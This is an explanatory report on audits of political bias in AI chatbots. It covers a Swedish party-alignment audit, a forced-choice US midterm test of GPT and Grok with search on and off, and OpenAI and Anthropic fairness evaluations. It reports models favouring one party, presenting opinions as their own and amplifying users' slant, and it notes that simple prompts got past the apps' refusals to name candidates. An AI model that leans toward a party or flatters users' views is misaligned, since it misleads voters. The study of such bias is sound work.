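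Comparisons between models are safer, because every model received the same prompts. Grok was more conservative than the others on both the third legal gender (−0.46) and repealing the act (+1.92). A tendency to agree can't explain this, because the conservative position meant opposing the first proposal and supporting the second. On whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.22 and the other models −0.03. Grok was also more supportive of a burqa ban and of prison sentences for children. Overall, however, it was as close to the Social Democrats as to the Moderates.

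The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose developer also made one of the models being judged. The researchers had not finished checking its labels against human labels. An error that affected all the models equally would not explain why Grok differed from the others.

Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Democrat-leaning models don't clearly match any party in Sweden because Swedish politics are further left than America's. This is plausible, but the audits differ in other ways. *IssueBench* used older models and short issue names, and it compared the models with the voters of two parties instead of the official positions of eight.

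### Forced to name a candidate

In October 2026, the research and design studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the US midterm elections. The studio used the developers' APIs with web search on, and its prompt ended "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent of the answers counted and Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent, but those figures leave out many answers. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, analyzed the published data, which cover 479 races with three answers per model in each.

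| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Chose the model's favoured party | 1,082 | 952 |

GPT chose the Democrat in 75 percent of all its answers, and Grok chose the Republican in 66 percent. The IBTimes UK headline *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) therefore overstates the result.

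According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, Grok and GPT agreed in less than 10 percent of races. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. But a forced choice measures how consistently a model takes a side, not how strongly it favours that side, since a person with only a mild preference for one party may vote for it in every race.

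The models' searches also differed. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and posts or pages from X in 41 percent. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and sometimes searched only for the Democratic candidate. To separate the effect of searching from each model's own lean, Parikh turned search off for 30 races and supplied the candidates' names. GPT chose the Democrat in 24 races, the Republican in 1 and nobody in 5. Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in 3.

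Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), while Grok's comes from its searches. The evidence for GPT is stronger. Without search, GPT kept its preference, whereas Grok mostly stopped choosing, so the test can't show which party Grok would have favoured. The same problem arose in a larger run, where Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races with search off and names and parties listed. That run also changed the access to search and the information about the candidates at the same time. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra input tokens that the researchers couldn't see or remove, so instructions from the company might have affected the picks.

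OpenAI objected that the study's test, which used a developer API and a prompt that required a recommendation, doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The study's own results support this, since both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question. The Princeton audit of real accounts also supports it, finding that ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate.

Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the apps' refusals and that the resulting picks largely matched the earlier ones. He also expects the lean to affect less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election, but the forced-choice test didn't measure that. The test is good evidence of how a voting adviser built on these models without safeguards might behave, but much weaker evidence of the answers ordinary users receive.

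### What the developers test

Developers' own tests measure fairness between political sides, not agreement with a population. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins with the aim that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*, the company wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics and scored the responses for five kinds of bias.

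When a response was biased, it most often presented a political opinion as the model's own, covered one side where several deserve attention, or used language that amplified the user's slant. MediaPost reports that the other two kinds of bias, refusing political requests and dismissing the user's view, were rare. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI reported 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models.

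The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because the total includes recipes, homework and computer code, the estimate is useful for judging how often users encounter bias, but not how a model handles politics. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean that one political response in ten was biased.

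Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argues that OpenAI's test doesn't really measure the objectivity the company promises. The five kinds of bias it covers mostly concern how a chatbot behaves towards the user and presents opinions, so a response could avoid them all and still contain factual errors.

Anthropic has reported political-bias results for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. Its Paired Prompts method compares a model's responses to matching requests from opposite political sides. A model fails if it writes a thorough essay for one side and a short, heavily qualified one for the other. Because two equally unhelpful responses would also match, a judge has to check that the model did what the user asked. GPT-5 and Claude disagreed on this check when they judged Llama 4.

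Even-handedness can conflict with a high alignment score. To keep matching a population, a chatbot would have to change its answers whenever public opinion shifted, while an even-handed chatbot would keep presenting both cases and write an equally good speech for either side on request.

The Swedish audit came close to a paired test by asking each model to argue both for and against every proposal. The models complied with 83 to 93 percent of requests to support a proposal and 97 to 99 percent of requests to oppose one. This gap is not evidence of a party lean, because some proposals came from the left and others from the right. A test of even-handedness would have to compare how often models comply with left-wing and right-wing requests.

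### Slant as readers see it

Readers can also judge slant themselves, without a judge model or a comparison poll. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of 24 models' responses to 30 political questions. On 18 questions, they perceived nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also perceived one in the models from seven of the eight companies.

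The agreement between the parties is the most useful part of this result, because if only Republicans had seen a left slant, the ratings might have reflected their own distance from the centre. But perceived slant can differ from distance from public opinion. Readers may see a factually accurate answer as slanted if one party disputes the facts, and may accept a balanced answer as fair even when most of the public takes one side.

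In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, one of the researchers writes that people rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025, and that neither Democrats nor Republicans seemed to want an AI that simply echoed their own views. The second finding fits the developers' aim of even-handedness better than it fits the idea of matching each group's opinions.

A Washington Post test from June 2026 suggests that the slant had not disappeared. The Post asked several models researchers' questions on contentious issues. According to *AI politically biased*, a reprint in Jewish World Review, the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question and only right-leaning arguments on one. Gemini mostly presented both sides. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that every chatbot in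 the test, including Grok, leaned left.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Swedish audit, in which OpenAI's model wrote the most neutral texts of the six models and Grok was the most conservative on migration and gender. The audits used different questions, languages and possibly model versions, and nobody has run both sets of prompts on the same models. Until someone does, any description of ChatGPT or Grok as "left-leaning" or "neutral" should include the model version, task and search setting.
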